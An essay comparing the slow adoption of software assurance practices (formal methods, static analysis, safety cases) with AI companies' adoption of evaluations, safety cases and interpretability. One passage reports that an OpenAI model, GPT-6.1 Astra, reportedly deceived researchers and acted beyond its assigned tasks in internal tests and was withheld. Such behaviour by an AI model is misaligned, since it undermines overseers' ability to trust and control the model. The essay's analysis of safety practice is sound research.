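# Why well-documented software safety practices go unadopted and what that predicts for AI developers

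## The practices, the levels of adoption and the argument from software to AI

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, together with the work that produces that confidence. Software engineers have had demanding forms of assurance for decades, such as mathematical proof and written safety arguments. Makers of aircraft software use them, but most developers of ordinary commercial software use them little, or only where a rule requires it, even though researchers have published the methods, the tools and many accounts of success. The companies that build the most capable AI models can now choose whether to adopt a newer set of safety practices. If software developers passed over good practices for reasons that also hold at AI companies, those companies may do the same, and the history of software would help predict how.

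### Four practices from software

Formal methods use mathematical models and sound logical reasoning to specify a system and check or prove its properties. The work starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. In the most demanding variety, deductive verification, a machine-checked proof shows that the code meets its specification. *Formal Methods* (Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, 2020) collects industrial examples. Engineers ran the analysis tools Astrée and Frama-C on portions of the code for several aircraft, including the Airbus A380. In 2011, Amazon's cloud division began checking its designs with TLA+, a language for writing specifications. The effort required varies a good deal across such examples, because a stronger guarantee usually takes more work.

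Static analysis is the automatic inspection of code for likely errors without running it. FindBugs, for example, checks Java programs and prints a warning where a program opens a file and never closes it. Such tools raise some false alarms and miss some real errors. The line between static analysis and formal methods is unclear. Huisman and colleagues list Facebook's Infer, which searches mobile apps for memory errors and other common bugs, as a formal method, while many programmers would call it a static analyser. Anyone counting users of either practice has to decide how to classify such tools.

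A safety standard is a published set of required development and checking activities, which are usually stricter when the possible harm is greater. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has four levels of rigour, from A to D, and recommends formal verification at C and D.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into argument, evidence, objectives and scope. A safety case differs from a standard in its objective, because the developer has to show that the system is safe enough, not just that the team followed the rules or ran the best available tests. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers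 are supposed to build a safety case from the start of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. In the safety case for an aircraft engine, a bird-strike test is only one piece of evidence, alongside the design decisions that made the engine likely to survive. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that serves only to approve a decision somebody has already made.

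### Three practices at AI companies

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluations relevant here test mainly for dangerous capabilities and for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes how Anthropic examined its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk. The company ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to a model helps novices with a task, and tested how well the model could automate work towards acquiring a pathogen. A company can compare such results with the thresholds in its safety framework, its published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risk.

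The idea of a safety case for an AI model comes from engineering. The closest things to finished examples are risk reports, such as Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR published an outside review of that report in March 2026. Feakins and colleagues object that most research on AI safety cases focuses on the moment of release. In that approach, the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and argues from those results that the model is safe, whereas an aerospace engineer would argue from choices made throughout development.

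Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside one of the company's models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model began to mention the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Safety researchers hope to find a pattern for deception in a similar way, before the model deceives anyone.

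### Announced, performed and binding adoption

Adoption of a practice can be announced, performed or binding. It is announced when a company says it will do something, performed when the company does it, and binding when the company lets the result change or stop a release. For example, publishing a plan to test whether a model can help with weapons is announced adoption, and running the tests is performed adoption. Adoption is binding only if a bad result can hold back the model.

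AI companies supply examples of all three. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including Mistral, that had not published one. xAI has a framework and has run some evaluations, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects a crossed threshold to a release decision. OpenAI went further in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. In internal tests, the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,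 and accessed apps*).

Surveys seldom separate the levels of adoption, though the numbers can differ greatly between them. *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis* (Beller, Bholanath and colleagues, 2016) searched the websites, contributor guidelines and code repositories of 122 popular open-source projects and found signs of a static analysis tool in 59% of the projects. Of the 36 projects whose developers answered written questions, 28 said they used a tool, most of them only occasionally, when a code change seemed to warrant it. Thirteen refused new code that caused new warnings.

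The public files of the same 36 projects suggest slightly higher adoption. Three projects showed traces of a tool although they used none, and one used a tool that had left no trace, so 30 projects had visible signs of a tool. The adoption rate among these projects is therefore 83% measured by signs in their files, 78% by reported use of a tool, and 36% by reported use of a tool that can keep code out. Even these figures probably overstate adoption in open-source software in general. Signs of a tool turned up in 83% of the projects that answered but in 59% of all 122, so the developers who replied were keener on these tools than the rest.

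Such numbers also change as other writers pass them on. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* cites Beller and colleagues as finding that 77% of 168,214 projects use static analysis, but the 77% comes from the 36 replies. The 168,214 projects come from a separate part of the study, on how projects configure their tools, and Beller and colleagues chose them because they contained a configuration file for a static analysis tool. Adoption figures also depend on what counts as using static analysis. In *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects*, a study of popular open-source software for embedded devices, only 3% of projects went beyond the trivial checks that a compiler makes.

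Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, gave the name "assimilation gap" to the difference between how many firms acquire a technology and how many deploy it. They measured the gap for three software technologies and found it very pronounced for computer-aided software engineering tools, which automate parts of design and programming, and more moderate for relational databases. They warned that an observer who counts purchases may think a technology is bound to spread when it is not. In a passage that Swanson quotes, they add that any two stages of adoption could define a gap. For a safety practice, the gap that matters most is between performing a check and being bound by the result, because a company can run a test, publish the result and release the product regardless.

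### Unadopted, or adopted only in some industries

Formal methods have been adopted to some extent. Huisman and colleagues report that aviation development standards incorporate them and that the authorities accept them as part of mandatory certification.

Chip designers also use formal property checking, in which a tool reasons mathematically about whether a design can ever violate a stated property. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, an account of a 2022 survey with 980 respondents, reports that 35% of designs used it. Automatic formal checking, a set of ready-made checks for narrow problems, reached 32%. Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* notes that automatic checking needs no specialist skills, whereas property checking historically did. Siemens' *Part 9* of the 2022 results adds that property checking is significantly more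 common on designs with more than ten million logic gates. Siemens sells verification tools and commissions the survey, though for the 2020 edition it kept its own customer list out of the sample to limit bias.

Chipmakers have an obvious motive to catch errors early, because an error in a finished chip can mean an expensive new version and lost time on the market. Only 24% of the projects in the 2022 survey got a working chip at the first attempt. Yet roughly two thirds of designs went without property checking, so formal methods can be comparatively successful in an industry and still go unused in most of its projects.

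In ordinary commercial software, Huisman and colleagues find that the many success stories have not led to systematic use in daily development. Many of them depended on a single academic who pushed hard and adapted the tools for one industrial partner. Facebook is one exception. It has no safety-critical software, but it runs Infer because failures would cost it a great deal of money. Elsewhere, much of the damage from a faulty program is external harm, meaning loss that falls on people other than the developer.

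The question is therefore why adoption is uneven, and the unevenness helps to test possible answers. Any explanation for the absence of formal methods from office software must also be compatible with their use in aircraft. Someone who blames difficult mathematics, for example, has to explain why it did not stop the aircraft engineers.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from software to AI runs as follows.

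1. The practices work, and they repay their cost.
2. Identifiable barriers kept them out of most software development.
3. AI companies face the same barriers.
4. Nothing at AI companies offsets those barriers.

The conclusion is that AI companies will adopt evaluations, safety cases and interpretability late, partly or in form only. Adoption is partial when only some companies take up a practice, or when a company applies it to only some of its models. It is in form only when companies announce or perform a practice but never make it binding, which is the AI counterpart of paper safety.

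This is an argument from analogy, so it can make the conclusion likely but cannot prove it. If the old barriers recur and nothing offsets them, late adoption is the natural forecast, whatever the practices are worth. Their worth determines whether late adoption is a problem. If formal methods cost most companies more than they save, the developers who ignored them were right, barriers are hardly needed to explain their choice, and AI companies might also be right to start slowly.

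The clearest evidence against the claim that the practices are worth their cost would be projects that used them and had no fewer failures than similar projects without them, or that spent more on them than they saved. A lack of evidence for the claim also weakens it, though less. Huisman and colleagues, who advocate formal methods, concede that concrete figures for costs and benefits are very difficult, if not impossible, to produce. Success in one field also wouldn't automatically carry over to another. Feakins and colleagues point out that the record of safety cases in older industries supports their use for AI only if AI developers adopt the techniques behind that record.

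A barrier is a condition that keeps an organisation from adopting a practice it knows about, so ignorance of the practice is a rival explanation. People have proposed many barriers over the years. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018) tabulates earlier studies that attributed non-adoption to missing skills, inadequate tools, poor fit with existing processes and high entry costs. These are mostly the judgements of practitioners and researchers, and the reasons people give for not doing something may not be what stopped them. A supposed barrier would no longer count as a cause if the practice had spread where the barrier was just as high, or had failed to spread after somebody removed it.

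AI companies may be in a different position from software developers if evaluations cost them little, they already employ people who can run them, and the tests fit easily into the way they release models. The AI practices may also meet obstacles that software never had. For example, nobody can yet specify "harmless" for a language model as exactly as a programmer can specify "sorted" when verifying a sorting routine. Such an obstacle might well delay adoption, but the forecast would then rest on facts about AI, and the software record would add little to it.

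An offset is anything that pushes a company towards a practice hard enough to overcome the barriers. It could be a law, such as California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It could also be pressure from customers, staff who take the risks seriously, or tools that make the work cheap. The evidence to look for is binding adoption, meaning that several companies delay or drop releases because of test results, even when they lose something by it. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is one such case. However, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities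 grow* (2026) notes, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. The pledges were also only announced adoption. Withdrawing one makes it easier for a company to release a dangerous model, but it doesn't show that the company has released one.

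## What practitioners say stops them

Since the early 1990s, researchers have repeatedly asked people who know formal methods why industry does not use them more. The answers come mainly from five studies. These studies are the natural place to look for the barriers in the second premise, but most respondents already used, taught or built formal methods, and very few had considered the methods and rejected them.

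### The respondents and the questions

In 1993, Stephen Austin and Graeme Parkin published the oldest of the five, a largely postal survey they ran at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Accounts of the sample differ. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, by Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler, gives 111 responses from a sample of 444. Lines (2021), in a talk on the laboratory's experiences with formal methods, said the laboratory sent out 800 questionnaires and got 444 back, and his breakdown of those analysed also adds up to 111. If Lines is right, the published percentages describe only about a quarter of the people who replied.

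*Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) reports on interviews with 31 people at nine organisations in American aerospace, including Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. Eleven of them worked for Davis's own employer, the avionics company Rockwell Collins. Fourteen of the 31 were experts, five were users, three managed users and nine were novices, a group the other studies rarely include. A poster on the same interviews, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (2013), adds that some of the 31 had never used formal methods, though the researchers had chosen people and organisations for their known interest or experience.

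Gleirscher and Marmsoler advertised an online questionnaire in LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and similar channels from August 2017 to March 2019. They received 216 responses and estimate that 1% to 2% of the people they reached replied. Half of the respondents had used formal methods in practice, as engineers or consultants.

Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 prominent specialists to take part in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*. The 130 who answered included three Turing Award winners. They could choose up to twelve factors from a long list of things that might limit adoption in industry.

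The most recent study covers only deductive verification. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 practitioners for about an hour each and analysed 29 of the interviews. Only nine of the 30 practitioners worked in industry, though 27 of the interviews dealt with industrial projects. Seventeen of the practitioners had helped to develop a tool they used.

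| Study | Form of the question | Skills | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and Parkin, 111 replies | Questionnaire, open question | 18% lack of trained staff; 18% training is costly and slow | 24% increased costs |
| Davis, 31 people | Interview, open question | 27 of 120 comments, the largest group | 6 of 120 comments, the smallest group |
| Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 216 responses | Rating of seven listed obstacles | Second toughest | Not on the list |
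| Garavel and colleagues, 130 experts | Up to twelve choices from a list | 71.5% engineers lack training | 26.9% too costly, with no perceived immediate value |
| Brugger and colleagues, 29 interviews | Interview, open question | 19 of 29 | 10 of 29 |

Tools also rank high. They were the most common answer in 1993, at 43%, and the second largest group of comments in Davis's interviews.

### The technology acceptance model

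Four of the five studies only collected opinions. Gleirscher and Marmsoler also tried to interpret theirs with the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis (no connection with the aerospace study) published in 1989 as a way to assess software through its users' perceptions. The model predicts whether a person intends to use a technology, mainly from two perceptions. Perceived usefulness is how much better the person thinks they can do a task with the technology than without it. Perceived ease of use is how little effort they think it takes, which for a formal method means the effort of learning, adopting and applying it.

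Gleirscher and Marmsoler inferred how useful and how easy to use respondents find formal methods from their answers to other questions. They asked whether respondents intended to use various formal methods more or less often than before, and intended use exceeded past use in every field of application listed. Since most respondents are not forced to use formal methods, Gleirscher and Marmsoler took this as a sign that they find the methods useful. Respondents also rated each obstacle as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough one. They generally chose moderate or tough, so Gleirscher and Marmsoler concluded that they find formal methods hard to use.

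The toughest obstacle was scalability, meaning whether the methods work on large and varied systems. Skills and education ranked second, and keeping proofs up to date ranked last. The other four obstacles were carrying results over from a model to the real system, reusing proofs, finding good abstractions, and tools.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler's inference about usefulness is weak. The model predicts intention from usefulness, but they infer usefulness from intention, which works only if little else produces the intention. Their respondents gave private interest as their strongest motive for using formal methods, and an engineer can like a technique that does nothing for the employer. The model also describes individuals, whereas management usually decides whether a company adopts a development method. An earlier adaptation of the model to software methods, which Gleirscher and Marmsoler cite,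 accounted for this by adding whether the organisation requires the method, whether it fits the way people already work, and what colleagues and supervisors think of it.

Fred Davis's 1989 research bears on the skills barrier. He found that use correlated more strongly with perceived usefulness than with perceived ease of use. If that holds for formal methods, difficulty alone shouldn't deter many people who believe the methods will help them.

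### The conflict over cost

The studies seem to contradict each other on cost. Brugger and colleagues name five main barriers, the first being that verification often fails a cost-benefit analysis, and one of their interviewees called it "ridiculously expensive". Yet only 26.9% of Garavel's experts chose "too costly, with no perceived immediate added value", little more than a third as many as chose lack of training.

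Comparing the counts removes most of the contradiction. Ten of Brugger's 29 interviewees (34%) raised cost and benefit as an obstacle, and 19 (66%) said that verification takes a lot of expertise. Garavel's figures are 27% and 72%. Brugger and colleagues drew their five barriers from themes in the interviews and did not rank them by how many people mentioned each. The two groups do not look far apart, though the comparison is rough because Brugger's interviewees had to think of barriers unprompted, while Garavel's experts only had to tick them on a list.

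The wording of Garavel's option probably also lowered the count. It combines a complaint about price with a claim about how other people see the benefit, and someone who believes that formal methods pay off eventually may hesitate to call them "too costly". When asked separately about return on investment, only 15.4% of the same experts called formal methods immediately profitable, while 70.8% expected a profit only in the medium or long term and 2.3% expected none. A company that needs its money back within a year would have reason to decline formal methods based on those answers, even though most of the experts who gave them did not choose the cost option.

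Cost's rank in the aerospace interviews also depends on how the comments are classified. Cost came last, with six comments, but Davis counted separately eight comments about missing evidence of benefits, most of them about decision makers seeing no advantage over testing. Three people said that formal analysis takes too long for the project timeline, and Davis put those comments under the industrial environment. If all 17 comments counted as doubts about whether the work is worth the time and money, that category would come third, behind education and tools. Gleirscher and Marmsoler left cost off their list. Several respondents wrote it in under "other", and the researchers classed it as at least a moderate obstacle but could not rank it.

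Even lack of training is partly a matter of cost. Employers can usually send people on courses or hire a consultant, and respondents to Austin and Parkin's survey complained that training costs money and takes time. The answers also depend on who is asked. Researchers who verify programs notice how difficult the proofs are, but they don't pay for the months of work. Davis interviewed only three managers, and Garavel and colleagues chose their experts for their standing in formal methods. So cost probably weighs more in companies' decisions than 26.9% suggests, but we can't tell from such opinions how much more.

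### The skills barrier

Complaints about skills cover several different problems. Of the education comments in Davis's interviews, seven were requests for general education about formal methods, six for more experts, six for training in how to apply the methods, and three for training the people who judge formal evidence when certifying an aircraft. Among Garavel's experts, 57.7% said that managers are not aware of formal methods. Strictly, that is ignorance rather than a barrier, and a talk may be enough to fix it, whereas an engineer who has to carry out proofs needs far more.

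Twelve of Brugger's 29 interviewees described a steep learning curve, as did 63.8% of the experts Garavel surveyed. Nine of Brugger's interviewees said that verification takes a different way of thinking from programming. For example, a programmer writing a loop to find the largest number in a list imagines a particular run, then tries the code on a few lists. To prove that the loop is correct in all runs, an engineer normally has to find a statement that stays true on every pass, such as "this variable holds the largest number seen so far", and then show that each pass preserves it and that it gives the right answer when the loop ends.

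When a proof attempt fails, the engineer has to find out why. The program may be wrong, or the proof tool may have failed to find a proof that exists. One of Brugger's interviewees called the difficulty of telling these cases apart "a common source of frustration". Twelve of the 29 interviewees said that doing the proof itself was among the hardest parts of the work.

Snook and Harrison (2001), in *Practitioners' views on the use of formal methods*, give a milder picture. They interviewed practitioners for about two hours at companies including IBM, Philips and Marconi, all of which had some experience of using formal specifications on full-scale products. A couple of weeks' training was generally enough for staff to assist on a project if an expert was at hand. Most of the team only had to read specifications and fill in details under direction, so a project needed few experienced modellers.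 The companies had mostly used formal methods to write specifications, and only some had also proved code correct, which may explain why so little training was enough. Their staff were also not typical programmers, since companies that use formal methods tend to recruit people who can cope with them.

Tool builders can remove some of the difficulty. *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven industrial users of Dezyne, a system for developing embedded software. Its language resembles an ordinary programming language, and the tool automatically checks designs for faults such as deadlock, where components wait for each other forever. The users reported little disruption to their work, though complex algorithms remained hard to express. One researcher works for the company that makes Dezyne, and all seven interviewees came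 from companies that had already adopted it.

The skills barrier is therefore real, but several facts suggest it isn't the main cause. Lack of teaching is a poor explanation for the early years, at least in Britain. Austin and Parkin also surveyed higher education, and 57 of the 60 institutions that replied were already teaching formal methods. Institutions that taught them were no doubt more likely to reply, and a course may do little good. One of Garavel's experts complained that such teaching "frightens off students and puts them off for life". Still, thirty years of graduates had at least been introduced to the subject by the time 71.5% of the experts said that engineers lacked proper training.

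Companies have also had the skills and not used them. Only one of the five companies that Snook and Harrison visited was still using formal methods as much as before, although all of them retained a capability or an interest. Garavel and colleagues report that employers in industry have been moving many engineers with expertise in formal methods to other work, especially artificial intelligence. If a shortage of people were holding companies back, one would expect them to keep their existing specialists working on formal methods.

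Chip design is a clearer test of whether skills determine adoption. If they did, automatic formal checking should be far more common there than property checking, which traditionally needed specialists. In the 2022 industry survey, the two were about equally common, so chipmakers, who have a strong motive to catch errors early, apparently found or trained the specialists they needed.

Skills still matter, because specialists are so scarce that most software companies couldn't hire one if they all tried at once, and a small firm may never find one. This shortage limits how fast a practice can spread among companies that want it, but it doesn't explain why so few companies want it.

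### The specification bottleneck

Before anyone can prove that a program is correct, someone has to write down what "correct" means. Brugger and colleagues were surprised to find that in some projects this step held up the work more than the proofs did. One interviewee said the difficulty was getting the intent "out of the head" and into formal or even ordinary written form. Seven of the 29 interviewees said requirements are hard to express formally, and four complained about how much specification there was to write.

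Five practitioners had trouble deciding how strong to make a specification. If the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items that went in. Such gaps are much harder to see in a large system, and a specification that closes all of them may be too demanding for anyone to prove. A successful proof does not reveal a gap, because it shows only that the code meets the specification as written.

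Snook and Harrison's interviewees also found formal specifications hard to write, though they thought that engineers with suitable training could read one about as easily as code. IBM and Praxis, a maker of safety-critical software, had both brought in expert consultants for the writing. According to IBM, it was too easy to produce a model that was consistent but lacked the abstractions needed to describe the problem. Snook and Harrison suspected that the notations contributed to the problem, since they let an engineer state detailed behaviour precisely but give little help with the overall structure. Opinions differ on how easy specifications are to read. One of Brugger's interviewees found them harder to understand than code, and in 1993 the most common complaint about the limitations of formal methods was that clients could not read the specifications.

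Some of the difficulty comes from the people in charge not having decided what they want, rather than from a lack of skill. Eleven of Brugger's interviewees said verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or of limited use without them. Philips told Snook and Harrison that it often refined the requirements for a consumer product while developing it, and that some products were finished before their specifications. Some of IBM's customers preferred to leave their requirements vague and hope for something better, because a precise document would have forced them to face compromises and take responsibility for the result.

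Lines describes a similar problem with an international standard for computer communication. Three people at the National Physical Laboratory spent three years writing a formal description of it and kept finding faults in the English text. Some passages used what their report called a "diplomatic form of words", and a formal description often could not reproduce the ambiguity. People drafting a standard in English can leave a disagreement open, but somebody has to settle it before the standard can be written in a formal language.

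The specification bottleneck fits the uneven spread of formal methods better than a general lack of skill does. Brugger's interviewees mostly discussed projects in algorithms and data structures, cryptography, security and systems code, where it is often possible to say exactly what the program should do. The bottleneck also fits Facebook's use of Infer, because a memory error is wrong in almost any program and nobody has to write a specification first. But the criticality of the software could also explain the pattern, since failures in cryptography and systems code have serious consequences, and 22 of the 29 interviewees gave criticality as a main reason to use verification. Hiring someone to write specifications will not help much until the company has decided what the product should do.

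### Stated reasons and actual causes

The studies include hardly any people who considered formal methods and rejected them, although these people could best explain non-adoption. Of Gleirscher and Marmsoler's 216 respondents, 36 had never applied formal methods in any field, and only ten of those did not intend to. Brugger and colleagues excluded one of their 30 interviews because the interviewee had no experience with deductive verification. A well-known 2009 survey of 62 industrial projects likewise covers projects that had used formal methods.

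Experienced users can say with some authority that specifications are hard to write, because they have written them. But they are mostly guessing about why another company never started using formal methods, and advocates' guesses are likely to favour the method. The experts in Garavel's survey readily blamed untrained engineers, reluctant developers and companies that neglect quality. Only 13.1% agreed that other approaches to software quality outperform formal methods, and only 7.7% agreed that formal methods focus on the wrong problems. However, two thirds faulted university tools, which many people in their field build.

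The answers also vary with respondents' experience of formal methods. In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, practitioners worried more about scalability and less about skills than people without practical experience did. Respondents who meant to use formal methods less seemed to find tools, and the step from a verified model to the real system, more difficult than skills. Scalability therefore ranks first partly because so many respondents had used formal methods enough to encounter the problem. Something else must have stopped companies that have never tried them.

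The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents tend to choose familiar reasons when researchers offer them. Gleirscher and Marmsoler were struck by how closely their conclusions matched those of Austin and Parkin, whose report they could obtain only after finishing their own survey. But they had drawn their list of obstacles partly from the literature, and Garavel and colleagues also took ideas for their questions from earlier publications. Austin and Parkin, Davis, and Brugger and colleagues asked open questions, which provide better evidence, and their respondents also named skills and tools as obstacles.

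These studies provide a good list of possible reasons companies don't adopt formal methods and a credible account of what makes the work hard. To find out which difficulties change decisions, researchers would have to follow companies that try formal methods and compare those that continue with those that give up, or observe what happens after someone removes one of the obstacles.

Snook and Harrison also report that IBM and Praxis both named the general acceptance that software contains errors as a main barrier to using formal methods. The supplier either includes the cost of later repairs in the price or charges the customer for them under a maintenance contract. One interviewee thought formal methods were the most cost-effective way to produce highly reliable software, but said that if the customer will accept unreliable software, "it is cheaper not to use formal methods". A supplier whose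 customers accept unreliable software would have little reason to adopt formal methods even if its engineers already knew how to use them.

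## Cost, and how well the benefit is documented

A supplier whose customers tolerate faulty software may be right not to use formal methods, depending on what the methods would cost and how many failures they would prevent. The argument's first premise rests on the assumption that the practices work and repay their cost. For formal methods, there is good evidence that a proof removes errors from the code it covers, but little reliable evidence that the savings exceed the cost.

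### The survey of 62 projects

The best-known figures come from *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009), which describes a survey of 62 industrial projects. The researchers sent questionnaires to people who had worked on 56 of the projects and used published accounts for the other six. Respondents said whether formal methods had improved or worsened their project's time, cost and quality.

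| Effect on | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

Woodcock and colleagues reviewed projects that had used formal methods. Their results suggest that the methods nearly always improve quality and save money far more often than they waste it, but the sample probably favours the methods. The researchers found the projects through the literature, mailing lists and their own contacts, and expected people who saw no value in formal methods to be under-represented. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a shorter account by the same researchers (Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues), warns that the review is "not a statistical survey" and gives no basis for general inferences.

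The survey also had no comparison group, so respondents had to imagine how their project would have gone without formal methods. One estimated that design had taken about 10% more effort than usual and presumed that maintenance had become far cheaper. The respondent admitted that nobody had measured either effect and that the presumed maintenance savings rested on "hypothetically assumed fault rates" for conventional software.

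The cost figures are the weakest. Only half the projects reported how formal methods had affected their costs, which suggested to Bicarregui and colleagues that pilot studies do not always collect the evidence later adopters need. An earlier draft of the survey paper, Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues' *Verification and Formal Methods* (2009), covered 54 projects and gave a different result. Only 10% of those projects expressed a view on cost, with 6% reporting an increase and 4% a decrease.

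In the draft, about two projects had saved money, compared with about 23 in the later version. The eight extra projects cannot account for that difference, so the researchers must have obtained new answers about the old projects or reclassified the existing answers. The figure for quality was 92% in both versions. Respondents were evidently confident that their software had improved, but the claim that formal methods usually save money depends on how the researchers handled a small number of vague answers.

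### What proofs have cost

The effort a safety practice takes is best documented for seL4, a microkernel, the small program at the core of an operating system that controls what all other programs may do. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code behaves as its specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the proof has 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

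Nine of the 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues therefore expected a team repeating the exercise on a new kernel to need eight person-years, six of them for the proof. That total is twice the estimate from a standard tool for building such a kernel with no special assurance. The eight person-years are a forecast by the people who developed the method, though they had better information than anyone else.

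Whether double the cost is expensive depends on the alternative. Klein and colleagues cited a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for certifying software at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, which would come to $87 million for seL4. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a 2016 blog post from the seL4 project, cites a much lower estimate of about $1,000 per line, which Green Hills, a maker of operating systems, gave for its own high-assurance kernel. The post describes seL4 as much cheaper than traditional high-assurance software even by that estimate, but two to three times as expensive as ordinary software.

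These comparisons largely explain who uses proofs. A company that has to provide high assurance anyway might save money by switching to proof, while one selling ordinary business software would pay two or three times as much for something its customers hadn't asked for.

The labour required also varies with the product and the team's experience. *Verification and Formal Methods* gives figures for the safety-critical software of the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which engineers developed with the B method, a way of deriving code from a formal model in steps and proving each step. Tools completed about 92% of the 27,800 proofs automatically, and engineers did the rest in 7.1 person-months. For a later airport shuttle, 43,610 proofs took only 4.6 person-months of manual work. These figures exclude writing the formal models, which ran to more than 100,000 lines for each system. But both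 teams did without unit tests, which check individual components and normally take up much of a programmer's time.

Repeated use seems to make the methods cheaper. The avionics company Rockwell Collins found that applying them again to similar products could cut their cost by as much as a factor of ten. But Bicarregui and colleagues noticed that very few published reports describe a second use, although 75% of their respondents said they would use similar methods again. Most companies may therefore have seen only the cost of a first use, when the methods are most expensive.

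### Comparisons with conventional development

The ideal test would be to build the same product twice, once with formal methods and once without. The chipmaker Inmos came close in the 1980s while developing a floating-point unit, the part of a processor that does arithmetic on fractional numbers. Inmos began with conventional methods, then started a parallel formal development when its engineers realised how many months of testing the unit would need.

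According to Woodcock and colleagues, the formal version was finished at least three months sooner, and Inmos put the cost of each month's delay at $1 million. Users later found two bugs in the unit's low-level code, both introduced after the verified stage, one by a translation program and the other by a manual optimisation. This is impressive, but it is a single component with an unusually exact international standard as its specification. The timing also comes from Geoff Barrett, who worked on the formal version.

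Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the Influence of Formal Methods*, studied an air traffic information system whose developers, at the British company Praxis, had designed some parts formally and others informally. Pfleeger and Hatton found no compelling quantitative evidence that formal design alone had produced better code. The whole system had few failures after delivery, which they credited to formal specification combined with thorough testing, since the specification had led to simple, fairly independent components that were easier to test. Their study relied on existing records, and the design methods had not been assigned at random, so the comparison could have missed a real benefit if, for instance, the developers had used formal methods on the harder parts.

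Sobel and Clarkson (2002) reported a much larger effect in *Formal Methods Application*. Teams of American undergraduates wrote a program to control a lift. All the programs by teams trained in formal methods passed the researchers' tests, compared with fewer than half of the other teams' programs. Berry and Tichy pointed out in a 2003 critique that the students in the formal group had volunteered for the extra courses, so they may have been keener or more able to begin with, and that they had also received more teaching. Sobel and Clarkson defended the study in a reply, but comparing volunteers with everyone else can't show how much of the difference came from the method.

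The most convincing evidence comes from researchers who were trying to break compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

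The CompCert compiler has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source program. The proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Yang and colleagues found some bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. But after about six years of processor time, they found none in the verified middle stages, where all the other compilers they tested had bugs. They had every incentive to find one, and their tests did not depend on anyone's opinion of formal methods. However, they did not measure whether avoiding those bugs was worth the effort of the proof.

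### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a particular piece of code meets a particular specification, given assumptions about everything else. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that run on several computers at once, looking for failures the proofs didn't cover. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. The study found no errors in the verified protocols themselves.

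In the original seL4 proof, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code worked correctly. They also left out the code that starts the kernel, so the proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4. Later work closed some of these gaps. For example, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the compiled code correctly implements the C code.

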